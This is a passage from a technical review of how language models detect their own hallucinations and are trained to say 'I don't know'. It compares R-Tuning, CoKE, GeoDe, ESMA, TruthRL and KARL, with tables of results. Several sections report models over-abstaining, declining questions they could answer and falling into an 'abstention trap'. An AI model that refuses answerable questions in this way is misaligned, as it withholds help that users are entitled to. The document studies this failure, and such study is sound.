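Many of these detectors assume that a model works differently when it recalls a fact than when it makes one up. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is true of only some errors. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. That association can help a model answer correctly that he taught law there, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Both answers draw on something the model has learned about Obama. By contrast, the model draws on very little when it gives Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about.

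Cheang and colleagues tested this by asking two open models for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of various people, 12,293 questions in all. For each answer, they blocked attention from the person's name, the main route for information about the name to reach the point where the model writes its answer. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed.

A large change means the answer depended on the name. The researchers used the average change for right answers as the cut-off. They called wrong answers with a larger change "associated hallucinations" and those with a smaller change "unassociated hallucinations". LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

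The model's activations showed the same division. In its later layers, the activations for unassociated hallucinations were fairly similar to one another, probably because the wording of the question influenced them more than the name did. Activations for right answers and associated hallucinations varied much more from person to person, and the two groups overlapped. A probe can learn to recognise unassociated hallucinations, but associated hallucinations form no such cluster to learn.

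The researchers then measured how well six signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations for the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
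| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All six signals worked well on unassociated hallucinations. Answer probability and popularity were no better than guessing on associated ones, and even the best probe was weak. A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in its test set. If most are unassociated hallucinations, the AUROC will overstate how well the detector catches associated ones.

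Cheang and colleagues separated the errors into two groups by blocking attention to the name, so a probe that uses attention to the name should easily detect unassociated hallucinations. They acknowledge that their attention results partly reflect this labelling. But answer probability and agreement among samples, which they did not use for labelling, show the same contrast between the groups.

The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning could teach LLaMA-3-8B to decline to answer. They trained it on 1,000 wrong answers replaced with refusals and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. The wrong answers were unassociated hallucinations for one version of the model and associated ones for another.

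| Errors replaced with refusals in training | Unassociated hallucinations declined | Associated hallucinations declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, about the same as its 28% rate for associated hallucinations. The training had therefore not taught it to tell those errors from right answers. Training on associated hallucinations instead hardly helped. These results come from one training recipe, and a small model may have less information to draw on than a large one. Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence or models that reason at length before answering.

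### Are errors easier to detect in scarce fields?

Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their questions into three groups by views of their Wikipedia pages. For LLaMA-3-8B, the least and most popular groups looked very different:

| Popularity of the person | Right answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

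Associated hallucinations made up only about 1% of the errors on the least popular people, compared with 29% on the most popular. Even so, there are several reasons to doubt that most errors in a field with little training text are of the detectable kind.

The AUROC figures come from a mixture of well-known and obscure people. Popularity alone separated right answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, so the probes may partly have learned to tell famous people from obscure ones. In a field where every name is obscure, a detector can't use that difference and has to pick out the few obscure facts the model knows. An AUROC of 0.93 on the mixture doesn't show that it can do this.

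Right answers are also so rare here that even a good detector would pass mostly wrong ones. If 5 answers in 100 were right, a detector that passed 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones would pass about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A stricter threshold could improve this ratio, but the tool would then answer very few questions.

A rare fact can also concern a popular subject. A question about a rare contraindication of a widely used drug would count as popular if popularity were measured by page views, and the model's many associations with the drug could produce a confident wrong answer. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated hallucinations are most common for popular subjects.

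Specialist terms that have an everyday meaning could cause the same problem. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and in engineering, "creep" is the slow deformation of a material under load. A model that has seen little of the technical use might answer with the everyday meaning. A town's bylaw might also define "structure" differently from the hundreds of other bylaws the model has read. The model would probably give the usual definition in every sample and assign it high probability. Cheang and colleagues' data can't test this prediction because they used only questions about people, partly to avoid ambiguous names.

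The hopeful inference is therefore most plausible for questions about names the model has hardly seen, such as that of an obscure chemical compound or a little-known court case, and much less plausible for rare facts about familiar things. A developer can roughly tell which problem a field has by collecting some of the model's wrong answers and asking each of those questions ten more times. If most of the wrong answers change, sampling should catch many of them. If most stay the same, the tool needs documents or a human check, because agreement among its answers is weak evidence that they are right.

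### Using a detector in another field

When a field has too few labelled questions to train a detector, a developer might use one trained on questions from other fields. Kadavath and colleagues tested how well this works for P(IK). They trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code. Each cell gives the AUROC (higher is better), then the Brier score (lower is better).

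| Test questions | Trained only on trivia | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61, 0.43 | 0.85, 0.11 |
| Code | 0.69, 0.16 | 0.88, 0.11 |
| Mathematics word problems (in neither training set) | 0.62, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.12 |

The version trained on trivia was very good at telling easier sums from harder ones, but its Brier score on arithmetic was almost five times that of the version also trained on arithmetic. Its probabilities were inaccurate, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have been wrong for arithmetic. On story completion, it gave such low probabilities throughout that a constant guess of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, would have been better. Training on more kinds of question helped even with the word problems, which neither version had trained on. However, it also changed the model from mostly underconfident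 to overconfident on them, which is more dangerous for a tool that should abstain.

These are changes of task. A change of field, such as from medicine to law, might be easier or harder. Farquhar and colleagues tested a closer case by training their simple probe on one question set and using it on another. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and elementary mathematics. The probe was less accurate on the new set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it isn't trained on labelled questions, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes tested. AUROC measures ranking, though, so a stable AUROC doesn't mean that one entropy threshold would give the same accuracy in every field.

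Similar scores can correspond to very different accuracy in different fields. Sheng and colleagues trained LSCL separately for medicine and finance, and for the commercial model Qwen-flash the cut-offs for "Know" were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.71. In medicine, 97.7% of the answers above the cut-off were right, but in finance only 83.8% were, although the method was meant to reserve "Know" for groups of answers that are right over 90% of the time.

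## Training a model to say that it does not know

A detector leaves the model unchanged and needs other software to act on its scores. A developer with access to the model's weights can instead train it to say "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong. This usually removes many wrong answers, but often removes right ones too. It is also hard to tell whether a trained model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know or has only learned to abstain more often.

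### Replacing wrong answers with "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, described a simple recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. If the model was right, keep the reference answer as the training target.
3. If it was wrong, make the target "I don't know" or a similar phrase.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

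After ordinary fine-tuning, one of the models said that the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in music, but after training with this method, it said that it did not know.

In Zhang and colleagues' main version of R-Tuning, the training data keeps every reference answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model can give an answer with a warning. They treated replacing answers as a variant, but later papers mostly test that variant and call it R-Tuning.

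The table shows how replacing answers affected LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023. The researchers trained it on half of the topics in each question set and tested it on new questions from both halves. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the reference answer to every question. The figures are shares of all test questions, and those for R-Tuning are calculated from its published accuracy and answer rate.

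| Test questions | Right before training | Ordinary fine-tuning: right, wrong | R-Tuning: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual, trained topics | 42% | 67%, 33% | 38%, 6%, 56% |
| Short factual, other topics | 34% | 42%, 58% | 23%, 7%, 70% |
| Multiple choice, trained topics | 41% | 43%, 57% | 24%, 18%, 57% |
| Multiple choice, other topics | 48% | 51%, 49% | 33%, 16%, 52% |

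R-Tuning produced at least two-thirds fewer wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning, but also over a third fewer right ones. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, it reduced accuracy by only 3 points on factual questions from the trained topics, but by 12 to 17 points on the other three tests.

This training does not help a model that knows almost nothing about a subject. Before R-Tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B correctly answered 21% of the multiple-choice questions from the trained topics, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Afterward, it declined to answer 94% of them and got 22% of the rest right, which is still no better than guessing.

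One weakness of R-Tuning is that it labels each question based on a single answer. If a model knows nothing about 1,000 questions with four options, it will still guess about 250 correctly, and R-Tuning will label those as known. It will also label a question as unknown if the model usually gets it right but happens to get it wrong that time. If a model gets two similar questions right 60% of the time each, they can easily receive opposite labels, and the model is then trained to behave in opposite ways on questions it can hardly tell apart.

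The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the trained factual topics from 42% to 67%, so training can change which questions a model answers correctly. R-Tuning keeps "I don't know" as the target for any question labelled unknown at the start, even if the model could answer it halfway through training.

### Dropping the borderline questions

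In their method, CoKE, Chen and colleagues label questions as described earlier, by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its answer, rather than by whether each answer is right. They sorted the questions in TriviaQA by this probability, labelled the bottom 10% unknown and the top 20% known, and dropped the rest, which left about 23,000 examples.

They also trained the model on three forms of each question: whether it knows the answer, the question itself, and whether it is sure of a particular answer. They penalized the model when its three responses were inconsistent. The responses agreed on 85% of trivia questions with the penalty and 42% without it.

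The next table compares CoKE with R-Tuning-style labels on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first figure in each cell is the share of originally known questions that the trained model still answered correctly. The second is the share of originally unknown questions that it declined to answer or now answered correctly.

| Test questions | Labels from right and wrong answers | CoKE |
|---|---|---|
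| Trivia (used in training) | 80.8%, 78.0% | 76.1%, 74.0% |
| Real search queries | 45.5%, 87.6% | 56.0%, 84.2% |
| PopQA | 62.8%, 83.6% | 71.1%, 83.0% |

CoKE was slightly worse on trivia. On search queries and PopQA, it kept many more of the right answers and declined nearly as many unknown questions. The advantage was less consistent for the 13-billion-parameter model, where CoKE's average across these two measures was 9 points lower on trivia, equal on search queries and 3 points higher on PopQA.

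CoKE needs no reference answers, but it labels confident mistakes as knowledge and so trains the model to keep making them. Labels based on whether answers are correct may not remove these mistakes either, since refusal training by Cheang and colleagues hardly reduced those based on real associations.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a probe to find the borderline questions. Their method, GeoDe, first asks the model 10,000 trivia questions and trains a probe to predict from its activations which ones it gets right. The probe draws a dividing line (in many dimensions, a flat surface) between the two groups. For each of the remaining questions, GeoDe calculates

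distance = (*w* · *x* + *b*) ÷ ‖*w*‖

where *x* is the model's activations at the last token of the question, and *w* and *b* are the numbers that the probe has learned. A positive distance means that the probe expects a right answer, and a distance near zero means that it can hardly tell. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions farthest from the line. It trains the model to answer those on the positive side and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

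An and colleagues give each result a reliability score out of 100. The score combines how well the model answers the questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it got wrong, and it is low if either is poor.

| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: R-Tuning, GeoDe | Qwen3 8B: R-Tuning, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 74.4, 77.1 | 75.0, 77.6 |
| Real search queries | 58.7, 64.0 | 58.7, 61.6 |
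| Science examinations | 63.5, 68.3 | 59.3, 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4, 30.7 | 21.0, 21.7 |

The gains are modest but appear in every test. They may come mostly from dropping borderline questions, with the probe adding little. An and colleagues also asked Qwen3 each question ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. This filter scored 76.2 on trivia and 60.0 on search queries. A second version of GeoDe, which reads the activations at the end of the answer, scored 75.6 and 60.0. The ten-answer filter takes more computation but needs no probe.

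Mislabelled borderline questions also seem to explain only part of the problem. Qwen3 trained on the quarter of questions nearest the cutoff still scored 73.2 on trivia, less than 2 points below R-Tuning.

The mix of training examples also affects how often a model answers. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share that had a real answer as the target. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In a field where a model knows the answers to only a tenth of the questions, R-Tuning would produce nine "I don't know" examples for each real answer. A developer would probably have to rebalance them to stop the model from abstaining on nearly every question.

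GeoDe and CoKE both set their labels before fine-tuning, so the labels can still go out of date. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that also receive retrieved passages, so the right label also depends on those passages.

### Training "do you know this?" to match the answer

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, train a model's statements about its knowledge to match its actual answers. They put each trivia question to the model in one prompt and ask whether it knows the answer in a separate one, so neither response can influence the other. The two responses together earn a reward:

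| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

With this reward, a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If the reward depended only on agreement, a model could get the maximum reward by answering everything wrong and always saying it did not know.

The training method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. It scores each copy on both prompts, moves the weights towards the changes with the highest rewards, and repeats. Park and colleagues chose it because the reward depends on two separate runs of the model, which ordinary gradient training does not handle easily.

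As with the *AwarenessBench* score described earlier, a model can reach high agreement by always giving the same verdict on its own knowledge. Park and colleagues' main measure avoids this:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers with "yes") − *z*(share of wrong answers with "yes")

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model whose "yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers has a *d*′ of 0, however often it says yes. Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate. The two middle columns below follow from their published figures.

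| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Agreement | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 91% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B before ESMA | 36% | 23% | 15% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA | 51% | 71% | 31% | 70% | 1.02 |

Gemini's 91% agreement is lower than the 93% it would have reached by always saying yes. ESMA made the small Qwen model's statements much more informative, but the model still said it knew the answer to 31% of the questions it got wrong. Its accuracy rose too, probably because the reward also favours right answers.

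The improvement carried over to a prompt that ESMA had not used in training. This prompt told the model to return "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. With an answer counted as a "yes", agreement rose from 60% to 78% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 67% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

In a harder test, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on half of a set of questions about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only trivia questions. On the fictional questions, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model can judge whether it knows newly learned facts, even when ESMA training includes no questions about them.

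The other published figures make this doubtful. Accuracy was 51.09%, so a model that always said it did not know would have scored 48.91% agreement. Agreement after ESMA was 48.97%, down from 53.92%. If all these figures cover the same questions, a *d*′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model answered yes, meaning that it knew, to fewer than one question in a hundred. The improvement would then come from very few answers, and the model would have answered no about almost every fact it had just learned.

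### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can keep the labels up to date, because it samples new answers from the model throughout training. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question several times, and every answer receives a reward. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

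Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. A right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for the right answer and −1 for each of the other seven responses. TruthRL's three-valued reward also gives +1 for the right answer and −1 for each wrong answer, but it gives 0 for each abstention.

| Response | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
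|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 | +2.65 | +1 | +1.98 |
| Abstains | 3 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Average | | −0.75 | | −0.375 | |

The right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same score as an error, so training discourages both. With the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above the group's average of −0.375, so training makes abstaining on this question more likely.

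The average three-valued reward is below zero whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. TruthRL therefore encourages abstention when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, which is the 50% threshold that a one-point penalty implies. Wei and colleagues say that groups containing a right answer penalise abstention, but the example shows that they don't always.

They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on three other sets as well. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved passages. The model declined to answer most of the remaining questions.

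| Test questions | Before training: right, wrong | R-Tuning: right, wrong | TruthRL: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 40.1%, 44.5% | 25.8%, 39.5% | 38.7%, 16.3% |
| Real search queries | 43.9%, 49.2% | 25.9%, 42.5% | 43.8%, 30.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 34.0%, 53.9% | 23.2%, 26.7% | 33.2%, 18.9% |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 10.5%, 64.7% | 4.5%, 25.2% | 8.2%, 16.0% |

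TruthRL removed 37% to 75% of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points, except with Qwen2.5 7B. On CRAG, that model's wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from Llama with retrieved passages.

R-Tuning did badly here partly because of how Wei and colleagues labelled the questions. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled it unknown only if all of them were wrong. A single lucky guess was enough to make a question "known", so the training taught the model to answer many questions it usually got wrong.

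The researchers also used these labels in TruthRL, rewarding the model for abstaining on questions labelled unknown. This lowered the average score, right answers minus wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched the model as it changed. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

A developer can also set the threshold for answering through the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns *a*, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG, with retrieved passages. The last two columns show the scores under two different penalties for a wrong answer.

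| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know" because it gives the best score when a wrong answer loses one point. If a wrong answer loses three points, a reward of +0.5 is better.

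### Keeping the model from abstaining on everything

Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups the three-valued reward makes abstaining more likely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. In one of their runs with small batches of training examples, the model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

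KARL changes the reward according to whether the group contains a right answer. If the group contains at least one, right answers get +1, while abstentions and wrong answers get −1. If it contains none, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the eight-answer example, KARL penalises all three abstentions because one answer is right, whereas TruthRL would reinforce them.

Like Gekhman and colleagues' lenient rule, this test gives credit for a single lucky guess. On a question with five options, eight random guesses include the right answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8), so KARL would usually penalise abstaining even when the model knows nothing. The test is better suited to questions with many possible answers, where a lucky guess is rare.

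The new reward does not remove the trap by itself. If the right answer in the example were wrong, the group would have three abstentions and five wrong answers. TruthRL and KARL would give the same advantages, +1.29 for abstaining and −0.77 for a wrong answer, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale between their rewards.

KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect. The other half use KARL's own reward, so the model continues to abstain sometimes. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Gao and colleagues tested each part on real search queries with Llama 3.1 8B:

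| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL's reward for all questions from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Simple reward for all questions in the first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

Using KARL's reward from the start gave nearly the same result as the researchers' own run of TruthRL (34.9% right, 53.6% declined, 11.5% wrong), so the first stage seems to account for most of the difference between the methods. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the model never abstained after a first stage with only the simple reward, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

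The full KARL method raised accuracy by 4 points over the untrained model, but the simple reward alone raised it by about 17. KARL may therefore decline some questions that the same model could have learned to answer, although the simple reward also encourages guessing, and some guesses will be right.

Gao and colleagues then tested the models on kinds of question that they had not used in training, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. These are the shares of right and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

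| Method | Trivia: right, wrong | Biomedical: right, wrong | Multiple-choice science: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6%, 27.1% | 55.8%, 43.9% | 81.7%, 18.0% |
| R-Tuning | 55.4%, 8.7% | 27.9%, 6.5% | 10.3%, 1.9% |
| TruthRL | 61.4%, 6.3% | 39.0%, 4.0% | 71.9%, 10.0% |
| KARL | 67.9%, 8.6% | 57.7%, 9.5% | 80.0%, 10.9% |

KARL kept the model's accuracy on biomedical questions and cut its wrong answers by over three-quarters. With Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on these questions stayed about the same (43.2% before, 43.0% after), but wrong answers fell less, from 35.0% to 21.8%.

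With Llama, KARL still gave more than twice as many wrong biomedical answers as TruthRL. KARL scores higher if each wrong answer loses one point, but TruthRL scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 3.4 points. With a penalty of 9, TruthRL scores 3 and KARL −28. KARL is therefore better for a general assistant, while TruthRL may suit a medical tool where a person handles the questions the model declines.

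The biomedical test is out-of-domain, but it doesn't show how the methods would work in a field with little training text. The untrained Llama model got 56% of these questions right, compared with 39% on ordinary search queries.

### Knowledge of the boundary or a habit?

A model trained to abstain might learn to use some internal sign that it lacks the answer. It might also learn that questions that ask about birthplaces, contain unfamiliar names or sound difficult usually call for "I don't know". Relying on such cues can work well on questions like those used in training but fail on others.

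R-Tuning has taught models to decline questions they could answer. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama declined 88% of the multiple-choice science questions after R-Tuning, although it had got 82% of them right without it. In Wei and colleagues' test, a model given R-Tuning on CRAG declined 91% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. A model trained with TruthRL instead declined fewer than 3% and kept its accuracy.

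Habit isn't the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues' figures also show which questions their model chose to answer after R-Tuning:

| Test questions for LLaMA-13B | Answered, if originally right | Answered, if originally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual, trained topics | 83% | 16% |
| Short factual, other topics | 60% | 14% |
| Multiple choice, trained topics | 57% | 32% |
| Multiple choice, other topics | 63% | 35% |

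A model that abstained at a fixed rate would have the same figure in both columns. This model separated the two groups, even on new topics. But it could have done so by declining all questions on topics it knew little about, or all questions about obscure people. Comparing questions of the same kind about equally obscure subjects would show whether it can also identify the particular facts it lacks.

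Tests with unanswerable questions are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because a model that always abstains would score 100%. LLaMA-13B, trained with the main version of Zhang and colleagues' method, declined 96% to 98% of such questions, including one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the "Leogoteo". An and colleagues found that trained models generally declined more questions about invented things than unanswerable questions about real ones. This supports the earlier concern about MetaMedQA's invented organ, that the unfamiliar name is itself a cue. A fairer test would add questions about real but obscure animals whose lifespans the model had given correctly before training.

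CoKE gives more direct evidence that the model learned to use its own confidence. The trained model almost always declined to answer when its lowest token probability was below 0.4, and rarely when it was close to 1. At the same confidence, it declined more often on question sets it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to use further information about its knowledge, but it may just have become more cautious with unfamiliar kinds of question.

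The reinforcement-learning results could also reflect a general sense of difficulty. With retrieved passages, TruthRL declined 24% of all CRAG questions but 84.5% of those that almost none of the tested methods got right. This is useful, but those questions are hard for models in general, so a model could learn to decline them without detecting gaps in its own knowledge. KARL's biomedical results rule out equal caution on all questions, but they don't rule out this explanation.

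Several controls would help to tell knowledge from habit:

| Control | Expected if the model tracks its own knowledge | Expected if it has learned a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare questions of one kind about equally obscure subjects | It declines mainly those it would get wrong | It declines right and wrong ones at similar rates |
| Change the format, for example to multiple choice | It still answers what it knows | It may decline nearly everything |
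| Train it on labels from a different model of similar ability | It judges its own answers less well | It does about as well |
| Teach it some new facts after the abstention training | It answers those and still declines similar untaught ones | It declines both, or answers both |
| Give the same number of "I don't know" targets to random questions | It no longer separates what it knows | It behaves much as before |

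The test with new facts needs the questions about untaught facts because fine-tuning on new facts can weaken abstention generally. A model that answers every question afterwards has not learned to tell the taught facts from the untaught ones. Park and colleagues came close to this control with their fictional events, but they taught the facts before the abstention training, and their figures suggest that the model then denied knowing almost all of them.

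The control with random targets requires only one extra training run and no additional labelled questions, so a developer could use it even in a field where such questions are scarce.

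## Working with few examples from the field

CoKE used about 23,000 training examples and GeoDe used 20,000. A customs office adapting a model to its country's rules might have only a few hundred pages of text and 50 questions checked by an expert. It could fine-tune the model on the text, test it with the 50 questions, borrow a detector from a field with more data, or have another model write more questions. Each of these can fail in ways that a small test is unlikely to reveal.

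### Teaching a model new facts

Training the model on the field's facts can damage what it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, keeping the size of the training set fixed and varying the share of questions graded Unknown. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned few of the Unknown examples, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all and did worse on questions it could previously answer.

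| Training examples | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Only HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Only MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Natural mixture of grades | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Only Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

In the last row, accuracy on the HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from training.

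Replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The next table shows results for a training set that was half known and half Unknown. The second row is calculated from the published accuracy and answer rate.

| Target for Unknown examples | Best stopping point: right, wrong, declined | After 50 passes: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43%, 57%, 0% | 39%, 61%, 0% |
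| "I don't know" | 36%, 22%, 41% | 34%, 21%, 44% |

This does not help the customs office, because the office wants the model to learn the facts that would be replaced with "I don't know".

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest why new facts encourage guessing. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a training example can still reduce its training error by giving the kind of answer that such examples usually have. It later responds to other unfamiliar questions in the same way. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, that model's predictions moved towards a 50% probability for each of B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

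In another version of the control, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another learned to give that answer to the same number of questions chosen at random. The first model abstained more as test questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on all of them. This is good evidence that matching the "I don't know" targets to the model's own gaps matters, not just the number of them.

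### Two kinds of damage

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column covers facts the model knew well beforehand and did not see in training.

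| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None offered | 96% |
| All weights, known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1% | 93% |
| All weights with self-distillation, known and new facts | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |

Self-distillation freezes a copy of the model early in training and penalises later versions when their word probabilities drift from the copy's. This lets the model learn the new facts while forgetting little of what it already knew. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, suits a developer who wants to teach the model the format of the answers and keep the facts in documents.

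When Kaplan and colleagues taught a language model the countries of 10,000 invented places, it became less accurate about real places, especially if the invented names resembled real ones. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the new names were recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and by 2.1 points when they were random codes. With a million facts, the drops were 39 points for the similar names and at most 4 for the codes. Specialist terms often resemble each other, so this could be a serious problem for small fields. For example, adagrasib and sotorasib are cancer drugs with the same target and the same name ending, and teaching a model about one might make it less accurate about the other. The experiment tested only place names, so it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

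The codes did little harm even though the model had no basis for the answers, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model already knew. Their result doesn't rule out that new facts teach guessing, because that habit would show up mainly on questions the model can't answer. Random names do plenty of harm on such questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on 20 invented contracts, with 20 questions about each, Llama 3 8B admitted ignorance on fewer than 5% of a set of unverifiable questions. One question asked for the delivery address in a contract it had never seen, between "Kbyymf SA" and "Fcgqkv Ltd". Before the training, the model said that it needed more information, but afterwards it gave a street and number.

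Developers can prevent this by restricting the training in two ways. They freeze a random 80% of the weights, which limits how far the model's activations can move. They also swap the names in each training question for random ones and penalise the model if its response to the altered question differs from its response before training. The model can then learn the terms of one contract and still answer "I don't know" to questions about neighbouring ones. On the contracts, freezing alone preserved 81% of the "I don't know" answers, name-swapping alone 63%, and the two together 95%, according to human judges. The model still learned almost all the new facts.

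These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for the customs office. The test questions concern made-up companies or creatures, whose odd names are a cue to abstain. The check for over-abstention used questions about very famous facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The model still answered 99% of those, but this doesn't show whether it would still answer a moderately obscure question about its own field.

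### A specialised model that lists fewer facts

Developers can also start from a model that someone else has already specialised, but it may know less than its general version. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the general Qwen2.5 7B with its Coder version, which has further training in programming. They asked each model for statements about 25 subtopics of a field, removed duplicates and had another model reject false or empty ones. They then pooled the accepted statements and calculated each model's share of the pool, which they call recall.

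| Topic | General model: recall, statements accepted | Coder model: recall, statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 57.7%, 89.2% | 42.2%, 86.4% |
| Machine-learning systems | 61.4%, 90.1% | 40.4%, 88.4% |
| Probabilistic methods | 66.7%, 81.0% | 34.0%, 60.1% |

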